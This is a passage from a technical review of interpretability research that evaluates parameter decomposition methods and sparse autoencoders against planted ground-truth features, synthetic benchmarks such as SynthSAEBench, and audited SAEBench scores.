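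APD and SPD disagreed on the original compressed-computation network. Both split the weights going into the neurons into 100 parts, one per input. APD also split the weights coming out of the neurons into about 100 parts, but SPD split them into 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure which result was right, but they now believe SPD's is and attribute APD's to a poor choice for the number of active components.

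They have good reasons for this, since SPD reproduced the original network's computation more cleanly. But SPD also helped determine the ground truth, so the result isn't independent evidence that SPD recovers it.

SPD is also sensitive to one of its settings, the weight on the importance penalty. Many subcomponents were active for each input when the weight was too low, and when it was too high, SPD too split the outgoing weights into roughly one part per input. The team later traced much of this splitting to a detail of the training procedure that let some masks become negative.

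### A network that was doing something else

Compressed computation got its name because the network's loss suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Each active input lies between −1 and 1, so the average square of ReLU(x) is 1/6. A network that uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and leaves out the other 50 would have an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network's error was about 0.06.

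Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they gave it a separate name. In June 2025, a team that included one of them, Stefan Heimersheim, published *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a reanalysis that traced the low loss to an unintended feature of the network's design.

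The network first places its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and reads its outputs by projecting back onto the same directions. Random directions are not quite perpendicular, so the residual connection leaks a little of each input into the other outputs. The neurons therefore have to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. The reanalysis reproduced the behaviour with a simpler network trained directly on

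y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. The extra term looks like a nuisance, but the network's apparent advantage depended on it:

- With M set to zero, the trained network did no better than 0.083.
- As the team made M larger, the loss at first fell almost in proportion, then rose again once M was too large.
- When the team trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately jumped to 0.083 or above.

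Braun and colleagues had favoured the explanation that the residual connection merely helps training reach a good solution. The last test rules this out, because the solution did not remain good once M was removed. The neurons' weights also lay mostly within the 50 directions that M amplifies most, and weights calculated from M alone, without training, also beat 0.083. The team has not fully worked out how the trained network uses M, so the "probably" in the title is appropriate.

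Braun and colleagues knew exactly what the network should output, but not how it would compute that output. The same task can even produce two different mechanisms. The reanalysis found that when many inputs were active at once during training, roughly half of the inputs got a neuron each and the networks barely responded to the rest. Similarly, many networks performed the retina task perfectly without separate modules for the left and right sides.

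The APD and SPD decompositions could still be right despite the reanalysis. The network responds to all 100 inputs in much the same way, so one part per input may be a good description of its incoming weights. But the results no longer show that either method can decompose a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, which was the reason for using this model.

A commenter on *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* suggested that training didn't produce a network that computes in superposition because of the squared-error loss. Computing many functions at once gives many slightly wrong answers, and squared error doesn't penalize the alternative, a few very wrong answers, heavily enough. The commenter proposed a loss that penalizes large errors more. Training without M on the fourth power of the error has since produced networks that handle all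 100 inputs about equally well, which makes them better test models.

### An induction circuit

Mechanisms are harder to list in advance in a transformer because attention moves information between positions in the text. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) chose a task that they argue has only one solution. The input is a sequence of random tokens in which a special token, s, appears once at a random position and again at the end. The network has to output m, the token that followed the first s.

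A network with two attention layers can do this in two steps. In the first layer, the position holding m attends to the previous position and records that it follows s. In the second, the final s attends to the position with that record and copies m from it. Researchers call this an induction head.

Christensen and Smith trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and applied SPD. They changed how it predicts causal importance, so that the prediction could depend on the other tokens in the sequence. Each layer has a query matrix (what a position looks for), a key matrix (what it can be found by) and a value matrix (what it passes on). SPD found:

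| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they should be active | Average number active there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, first layer | 1 | m | 1.00 |
| Key, first layer | 1 | first s | 1.00 |
| Value, first layer | 1 | first s | 1.00 |
| Query, second layer | 1 | final s | 1.00 |
| Key, second layer | 1 | m | 1.00 |
| Value, second layer | 11 | m | 5.05 |

The subcomponents were almost never active anywhere else, except that the first layer's key subcomponent was also active on 18 percent of random positions. The second layer's value matrix needs more subcomponents because it must carry the identity of m, which could be any of 128 tokens.

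This matches the expected circuit well. Christensen and Smith also confirmed part of it directly. When they removed the position information that the first layer uses to form m's query, m's attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The decomposed network's output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention matched less closely in the first layer than in the second.

They still warn that ground truth is difficult to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations, which delete parts of the network and observe the effect. The argument that the task forces this circuit is plausible, but the same kind of argument failed for compressed computation. The argument is much safer here because they also looked at where each matrix acts and tested the steps separately.

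Christensen and Smith then used SPD to decompose GPT-2 small on just two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD marked 96 subcomponents as active. In the first MLP layer, suppressing two subcomponents for Bryant, or one for Woods, made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on other facts. Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores these facts, but they note that earlier work had shown that a fact can be edited in a place where the network doesn't store it. GPT-2 has no known ground truth against which to check their suggestion.

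### A language model tested by masking

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these matter at any one position in the text.

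Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds two main losses to SPD. One discourages subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because these may serve several unrelated functions. The other uses masks chosen to do as much damage as possible, because random masks can miss a bad combination when many small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 or −0.1 to an output, with 50 of each, so they sum to zero. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but deleting only the negative ones shifts it by 5.

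With no known mechanisms to compare against, the main check is whether the model still works when it has to rely on the subcomponents marked as important. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its loss at predicting text under several kinds of mask. They also translated each loss into the share of the original training at which the original model had done equally well:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
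|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Even with every subcomponent on, they perform slightly worse than the original network, because a small leftover part of the weights belongs to none of them. Random masks do less harm than deleting every subcomponent with g = 0, because on average they leave the unimportant subcomponents half on. If the unimportant subcomponents made no difference, random masking and deletion would both match the original.

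The differences in loss are small, but late in training a small improvement takes a lot of computation. A model that keeps only the important subcomponents performs about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the corresponding figure was 10 percent when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they caution that the two figures may not be comparable.

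Masks chosen to do damage had a much larger effect, which grew with the length of the search for them. The divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not robust at 160 steps. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but this leaves no agreed level of robustness that a correct decomposition should reach.

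They call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a decomposition to be faithful to the model's mechanisms. If a decomposition doesn't reproduce the model, it has missed something or included something spurious. Even with good reconstruction, it might have replaced a general mechanism with many narrow pieces, each tailored to a few inputs. Judging by the figures for the important subcomponents alone, this decomposition reproduces the model only approximately.

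To look for narrow pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they made the same comparison with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. Conjecture had hoped to find a similarly stable number for SAEs on a language model but did not find one.

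The count has some support from planted tests, because SPD used exactly five of its 20 subcomponents for W in the toy model with five features. In the language model, a stable count shows that extra capacity doesn't make the method split its pieces further. But it could equally be the number that minimizes VPD's losses, just as a merged latent can give an SAE a lower loss no matter how many times the training is repeated.

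Bushnaq and colleagues also tested individual subcomponents. Many attention heads in the model attend to the previous token, and deleting one query subcomponent greatly reduced this behaviour across heads. In another experiment, they used their findings about the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. Correctly predicting the effect of an edit is better evidence than a plausible label, but it covers only the few mechanisms that someone has studied. These tests don't show whether there is a complete and correct list of mechanisms to compare with. Bushnaq and colleagues say in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks other than toy models have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

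## Large synthetic benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, 2026

The toy models that exposed absorption and hedging had only a handful of planted features, and each paper built its own. Such models can isolate a cause, but they can't settle which kind of SAE is best, because the answer may change when thousands of features interact in several ways at once. In 2026, two teams ran larger tests of the leading kinds of SAE. Both found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery of the planted features, but they disagree about which kind of SAE recovers the most features.

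The SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most latents inactive:

- **TopK** keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, k per input on average, so some inputs use more latents than others.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent a learned threshold, sets its activation to zero below that threshold, and penalises the number of active latents.
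- **Matching Pursuit** picks latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained.

Matryoshka SAEs add nested losses to a rule of this kind, which is BatchTopK in the first of the two tests.

### How SynthSAEBench-16k makes its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine superposition, correlation and hierarchy in one generator. They published a standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, so that researchers can compare scores across papers. Three parts of it are the same for every sample:

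- **Directions.** There are 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, which 100 steps of gradient descent push slightly apart. A feature's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the width of Gemma-2-2B.
- **Frequencies.** As with words in a language, a few features are common and most are rare. The target frequencies run from 40 percent of samples down to 1 in 2,000.
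- **Trees.** There are 128 root features, each with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. This covers 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone.

The generator then makes each activation vector in five steps:

1. It draws a normally distributed number for every feature. The numbers are correlated because they partly depend on 25 shared random factors.
2. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that matches its frequency. Before any adjustment for the trees, the threshold is 0.25 for a feature that should fire on 40 percent of samples and 3.29 for one that should fire on 1 in 2,000.
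3. Each firing feature gets a strength, which averages 5 for the most common feature and 4 for the rarest.
4. The generator switches off any child whose parent is off, keeps at most one child of each parent, and makes a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
5. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a small fixed offset.

Switching off children would make them too rare, so the generator first raises the rate at which they pass their thresholds. If a child should appear on 1 percent of samples and its parent on 10 percent, the child must pass its threshold on 10 percent of samples, or slightly more to allow for competition with its siblings.

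On average, 34 features fire at once, and the resulting vectors are about 28 units long, like those in one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. In 768 dimensions, a vector of this length typically has a projection of about 1 in size onto a random direction, so interference gives an absent feature a projection of about that size, compared with 4 or 5 for a feature that fires.

The features' firings are themselves correlated here, whereas in Conjecture's data only their probabilities of firing were. The shared factors make only a small difference. With the standard settings, the numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Most of the dependence comes from the trees, which fits the finding that changing the strength of the random correlations had a much smaller effect than changing the amount of superposition.

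### Matryoshka SAEs and supervised probes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds at each value. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, an automatic controller adjusted the sparsity penalty to reach the chosen L0. They did not train plain TopK SAEs.

The benchmark's web page, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, gives the exact scores at an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features fire at once:

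| SAE | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

All the standard deviations are below 0.005, so the differences between most types are far larger than the variation between runs. The Matryoshka SAE has the best latents by both F1 and MCC. Random latents would have an MCC of roughly 0.15, so every type has learned something about the planted directions.

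Low explained variance need not be a fault in this benchmark, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction as poor. An SAE that had learned exactly the 4,096 most common features would miss about nine of the 34 active features. Since all features have similar strengths, it would explain only about three quarters of the variance. An SAE of this width can score much higher only by using its latents for something other than single features, for example by hedging.

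At an L0 of 20, the ranking is less clear. The Matryoshka SAE still has the highest F1 (0.860, compared with 0.824 for JumpReLU and 0.818 for BatchTopK), but BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC (0.753 compared with 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAE's decline at low L0 to dead latents. They think absorption explains why some other types do better at 20 than at 25. An SAE whose latents absorb parent features needs fewer active latents per input, so if it has to use 25, some of them probably fire when their feature is absent.

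No SAE came close to supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true firings as labels, and got an average F1 of 0.974. A linear readout can therefore detect these features almost perfectly despite the interference, though this doesn't prove that a method without labels could find the same readouts.

Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may come from the scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the best threshold for each probe, whereas they counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. A latent that often fires weakly when its feature is absent would score better with a higher threshold. The two averages also cover slightly different sets of features, because the latents may not match the 4,096 most common features.

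To test how much the results depended on the configuration, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees. Matryoshka SAEs still did best on recovery, and Matching Pursuit SAEs on reconstruction. The results changed when each feature's strength varied much more from sample to sample. F1 fell for every type of SAE, and the standard L1 SAE, normally the worst on MCC, became the best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the greater variation had these effects.

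### Matching Pursuit and chance overlaps

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. The remainder r starts as the whole input, and each time the SAE picks a latent, with direction w, it subtracts that latent's part:

r ← r − (w · r) w

It stops after k steps. In the results at an L0 of 25, this gives the best reconstruction and the worst F1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by keeping the 16,384 features and reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the feature directions overlap more. For Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoders, explained variance rose while MCC and F1 fell. For the other types, explained variance fell, as one would expect when interference increases.

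A 25-step search through a large dictionary can explain a lot of variance in a small space without finding any of the features. Even if the latents were random, the best of 4,096 would remove about 5 percent of the squared length of a random vector in 256 dimensions, compared with less than 1 percent in 1,536.

When an SAE's method of choosing latents is more flexible, good reconstruction is a less reliable sign that it has found the right features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting to superposition noise. It differs from the usual overfitting, in which a model memorises its training samples, because the generator supplies new samples and the SAE reconstructs those well too.

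O'Neill and colleagues showed that one-step encoders infer feature strengths less accurately than slower methods when both use the true dictionary. But an SAE must learn its dictionary and encoder together, and a flexible encoder can compensate for wrong dictionary directions that would impair the performance of a simple encoder more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple linear encoders remain hard to beat.

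### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues used simpler features but many more of them per dimension. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with features that fired independently and 20 active on average. They argue that earlier planted data typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs on real models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions. Their SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a wrong choice of width or L0 can't explain a failure.

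The interference typically gives an absent feature a projection nearly half as large as a present feature's, compared with a fifth to a quarter as large in SynthSAEBench-16k. An average input has 3,180 absent features, so many will look present by chance.

In one version, every feature fires on 0.625 percent of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of around 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

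TopK's success shows that the data contain enough information to recover the dictionary, and that a one-step encoder trained on reconstruction error can recover it. The other three SAEs must therefore have failed because of their objectives or their training.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. In theory, BatchTopK seems to match the data better, because the number of active features varies from sample to sample, usually between about 15 and 25, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can follow this variation.

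In the other version, the features' frequencies range from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four types had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly the common ones. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

These percentages give the same weight to a feature that fires once in 300,000 samples as to one that fires once in 16. If each SAE had recovered features in order of frequency, TopK's 43 percent would cover nearly 99 percent of all firings, while the other three types' 7 to 9 percent would cover only 50 to 60 percent. So TopK probably missed little of the activity on a typical input, but a researcher looking for a rare feature would still be unlikely to find it. The other three types missed a large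 part of even the common activity, and their explained variance did not reveal this.

### Two rankings on the same benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues then ran the same four types on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by MMCS, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used MCC and F1:

| SAE | MMCS, k = 20 (Korznikov and colleagues) | MMCS, k = 100 (Korznikov and colleagues) | MCC, L0 = 20 (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | F1, L0 = 20 (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) |
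|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | not trained | not trained |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.743 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.753 | 0.818 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.746 | 0.860 |

TopK comes first and Matryoshka last in Korznikov and colleagues' results, while Matryoshka comes first overall in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, which don't include TopK. The disagreement about Matryoshka is fairly small at an L0 of 20, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's MCC puts it just below BatchTopK. But their scores for the three types are within 0.01 of one another, while Korznikov and colleagues' scores differ by more.

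F1 penalises absorption, but MMCS may not, because absorption can leave a latent's direction intact. MMCS therefore misses much of the benefit that the Matryoshka loss should bring.

The sparse autoencoders in the benchmark's own paper had 4,096 latents. Korznikov and colleagues say they kept the hyperparameters of their other experiment but don't state the width. Their scores imply it was much larger than 4,096. If 4,096 latents had to represent 16,384 features, each would represent four on average. A latent representing four perpendicular features does best by pointing along their sum, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, so MMCS could not rise much above 0.5. By the same reasoning, TopK's MMCS of 0.825 requires roughly 11,000 latents or more, assuming the score averages over all the planted features, as it did in the 3,200-feature experiment. A width equal to the number of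 features, also as in that experiment, would fit the score.

If so, the two teams tested different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs were too narrow to represent every feature, so an SAE does well on their test if it still avoids mixing features within a latent. When an SAE has a latent for every feature, how many features it recovers matters more.

The settings k = 20 and k = 100 lie below and above the true L0 of 34, and k = 100 is far outside the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried. At k = 20, an SAE can't use a separate latent for each active feature. The 20 strongest features would account for at most about three quarters of the variance, yet TopK's explained variance was 0.897. Many of its latents must therefore combine features, such as a parent and its child, or exploit chance overlaps as Matching Pursuit does. MMCS only lightly penalizes latents that lie between two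 features.

SAEs often have an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict whatever the live ones leave unexplained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the usual version works poorly for Matryoshka SAEs, because the smallest nested level leaves much more unexplained than the whole SAE does. Giving each level its own auxiliary loss improved the results, especially at low L0, but some latents still died. Korznikov and colleagues don't say which auxiliary losses they used on SynthSAEBench, how long they trained or how many seeds they ran. Their Matryoshka SAEs may have had many dead latents, which would lower MMCS.

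Any of these differences could account for part of the disagreement, and neither paper isolates their effects. A direct test would be to train TopK and Matryoshka SAEs at both widths, with the same samples and suitable auxiliary losses, and report all three scores. At the narrower width, this would take less than half an hour of GPU time per SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage is general. On Gemma-2-2B, versions of TopK with randomly fixed weights did nearly as well as the trained one, so they call its success on synthetic data an artifact of the simplified setup. But TopK also led on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and hierarchical, so features firing independently can't fully explain its advantage.

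### A new method with the benchmark as its target

By October 2026, researchers were using SynthSAEBench to test new methods. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate BeFOND, a sparse coding method that has no encoder. The team includes Bruno Olshausen, who worked with David Field on the 1996 control images, and David Chanin, who co-created the benchmark.

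BeFOND treats every latent as either on or off and estimates the probability that it is on. It starts from low probabilities and revises them repeatedly. In the simplest case, the evidence for latent i at each step is

wᵢ · x − ½‖wᵢ‖² − Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) rⱼ, summed over all other latents j

where wᵢ is the latent's direction and rⱼ is the current probability that latent j is on. The sum subtracts evidence that other latents already account for, which statisticians call explaining away.

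Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn that either rain or a sprinkler could explain. When the state of the roof favours neither explanation, each has a probability of 0.29. If the roof is wet, rain becomes very likely and the sprinkler's probability drops to 0.03, even though the lawn is just as wet. BeFOND's estimate for the sprinkler falls from 0.23 to 0.02. The best encoder that computes each latent from one weighted sum of the inputs lowers its estimate only from 0.14 to 0.06.

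They prove that, apart from special cases, no such encoder can give the exact probabilities if features overlap. The result covers JumpReLU, and also BatchTopK once it uses a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on the values of all the other latents. This difference might help explain TopK's success on the crowded data of Korznikov and colleagues, but that is an untested guess.

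BeFOND also trains the dictionary with a natural gradient. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active. For the same error, a latent that fires on 1 in 2,000 samples gets an average update 800 times smaller than one that fires on 40 percent. The natural gradient rescales the updates to compensate. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, all latents then learn equally fast. In their analysis, Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, corrects only part of the imbalance.

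The two main comparisons on the benchmark each used three seeds. With 4,096 latents, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, and no dead latents. With 16,384 latents, one for each feature, it had the highest MCC, average F1 and F1 for the rarest quarter of features.

Tests that removed parts of the method support both explanations. In 256 dimensions, MCC was 0.28 when latents couldn't influence one another, barely above the roughly 0.25 expected from random directions. Allowing latents to suppress one another raised it to 0.69. At full width, the complete method had a higher MCC after 1,000 updates than two versions that learned with ordinary gradients had after 100,000, though Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version's settings separately.

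BeFOND's success also qualifies the lesson of Matching Pursuit, because it suggests that a powerful encoder does not have to learn the wrong features. Both methods choose latents in many steps, but BeFOND recovers more features as well as inferring more flexibly, so the details of the objective matter. Training BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK.

The baseline results in this paper add to the doubts about rankings of SAE types. In 1,536 dimensions, JumpReLU SAEs had an MCC of 0.74 and BatchTopK SAEs about 0.64, although the two are nearly equal in the standard benchmark. One Matryoshka run scored 0.67. The comparison omits plain TopK, which did best in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

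More generally, methods may score well on a popular benchmark because they fit its generator. BeFOND assumes that a feature is either on or off, which is close to true in SynthSAEBench, where most features fire at nearly the same strength every time. Vafaii and colleagues also switched off the rule that ties a child's strength to its parent's, which makes the strengths vary even less. This change may have helped BeFOND, and it means their scores are not directly comparable with those on the benchmark's page.

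They also adjusted several of BeFOND's settings to the number of dimensions. New samples from the same generator protect against memorising the data, but they can't show whether the settings suit only this kind of data. The obvious check is to let the strengths vary widely, since only that change overturned Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking by MCC.

Results on Gemma-2-2B give some reassurance that BeFOND is useful beyond its synthetic target. With about 524,000 latents, classifiers using a single BeFOND latent had an accuracy of 0.789, a small advantage over the 0.774 for Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same number of tokens. On a test of changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing the others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748.

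## Checking the synthetic results on real networks, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who compares SAEs on a language model has to use scores that don't require knowing the true features, as Vafaii and colleagues did when they tested BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B. It is unclear how well such scores track recovery of those features. Some researchers have therefore studied networks trained on inputs simple enough to describe completely. Others have used planted features to check the scores, or have scored SAEs that can't have learned much.

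### Board games and formal languages

The moves played so far in a board game determine the position, so a researcher can write down what is on every square. A network trained on those moves still has to learn its own way of representing the position.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a GPT-style network trained on lists of Othello moves and given no information about the rules or the board. The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, although Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. A nonlinear probe could recover the board state from the network's activations.

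*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used an Othello network of this kind and a chess network with the same architecture. The chess network was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time. A linear probe can read the board from its activations, so the position is available in a form that an SAE could in principle find.

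In a chess network, the natural candidates for features are facts such as "there is a knight on F3". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess network than from one with random weights. Both networks receive the same moves, so at least some of what the SAEs found must come from training.

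But researchers who know the board still don't know which features the network uses to represent it. For example, an Othello network could represent each disc as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Both schemes work equally well for choosing legal moves. Suppose the network uses the second scheme, and an SAE has a latent that fires exactly when the player about to move has a disc on D3. If the latent is scored against black and white discs, and each colour and each player's turn is equally common, its precision, recall and F1 for "black disc on D3" are all 0.5, even though it has perfectly recovered a feature of the network.

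The probe can't show which scheme the network uses, because the probe can combine several features to predict one fact about the board. An answer key that covers only squares and pieces also leaves out anything else the network might represent, such as a threat to two pieces at once.

Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, raise the same problem. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs on transformers trained on such languages. Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that the features SAEs reconstruct don't faithfully represent a model's computations.

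A network that models a language of correctly nested brackets needs to keep track of how many brackets are open. It could represent this depth with one direction whose strength grows as depth increases, or with a separate direction for each depth. If the brackets nest up to ten deep, the grammar is compatible with one feature or ten. An SAE that finds ten latents might have split a single feature, or the network might have ten features.

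Game networks also differ from language models in how many features they use at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports far denser features in an Othello network than in language models, with L0 in the late MLP layers close to 128, the width of the network. Any vector of 128 numbers is a weighted sum of 128 independent directions, so a dictionary that uses about that many at a time is hardly sparse. The paper acknowledges that its dictionaries were probably not trained optimally, but some of the density is expected, because on a full Othello board 64 facts of the form "this square holds this player's disc" are true at once. An SAE might therefore fail on Othello because the board is not sparse, and still work on text.

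### Using planted features to test the scores

SAEBench is the standard collection of scores for SAEs on language models. Chanin used planted data to test three of them:

- **Sparse probing** picks the k latents most informative about a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. The score is its accuracy.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains classifiers for several related classes, such as professions. It switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
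- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, in which, for example, every doctor is male. It switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The test used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench-16k, one for each of five SAE types at seven values of L0. Chanin also built an oracle, a perfect SAE whose 4,096 latents have the directions and activations of the first 4,096 planted features. The concepts were single planted features or combinations of them, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both firing". The test included combinations because a concept that people find natural might not correspond to one feature in a network.

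If a score works, it should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does. The table gives the rank correlations, which are 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The concepts are all based on the 4,096 most common features:

| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
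| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well but reaches its ceiling too early. With 16 latents, almost all trained SAEs detected single features with accuracy above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

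TPP does not correlate with MCC at its standard setting of N = 10. It does at N = 500, but the correlation is even stronger (0.71) when the concepts come from the rarer features, for which the SAEs shouldn't have latents. Chanin included these rarer features as a negative control and suspects TPP tracks some kind of mixing between features.

At N = 10, SCR seems to rank the 35 trained SAEs acceptably, but it scores the oracle below 11 of them. At N = 500, better SAEs tend to get lower scores. One possible reason is that a good SAE represents the spurious feature with only a few latents, so switching off 500 removes hundreds of unrelated ones. Chanin did not test this explanation. When he changed how often the planted features fired or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between SCR and MCC at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

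The unreliability of SCR may explain why a test of removing spurious concepts disagreed with the other tests in *Feature Hedging*.

### What the scores leave out

Chanin also damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B on purpose. He shuffled the latents' directions, so that each latent fired at the usual times but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. As a second control, he built an SAE with random weights and set its threshold to give the same L0:

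| SAE | Sparse probing (k = 5) | Automated description | Attribute editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The description test is the same kind that Cunningham and colleagues used. The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one attribute of a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing the others.

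Shuffling the directions doesn't change the probing or description scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. MCC wouldn't reflect the damage either, because it depends only on the directions, regardless of their order. The last row also shows that a random SAE scores 0.74 on sparse probing, so that score isn't a sign of partial success.

The scores are also noisy. Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single comparison to be meaningful. The minimum gap is 0.012 for sparse probing with five latents and 0.035 with one. For TPP at N = 50 it is 0.083, almost as large as the SAE's average score of 0.094.

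To see whether the scores could separate similar SAEs, he trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants by more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. So the measures that separate SAEs most clearly are mostly ones that planted tests have shown to be poor guides to recovery. TPP and SCR at N = 500 fell during the training of four other, very different SAEs, as if training had made them worse.

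Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR. The most reliable score in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, though it also distinguished similar SAEs poorly. He cautions that even a score that passes these checks might be wrong on language models. The planted tests also use a single generator, and they can't test the description and editing scores because the planted features have no meaning to put into words.

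### Agreement between training runs

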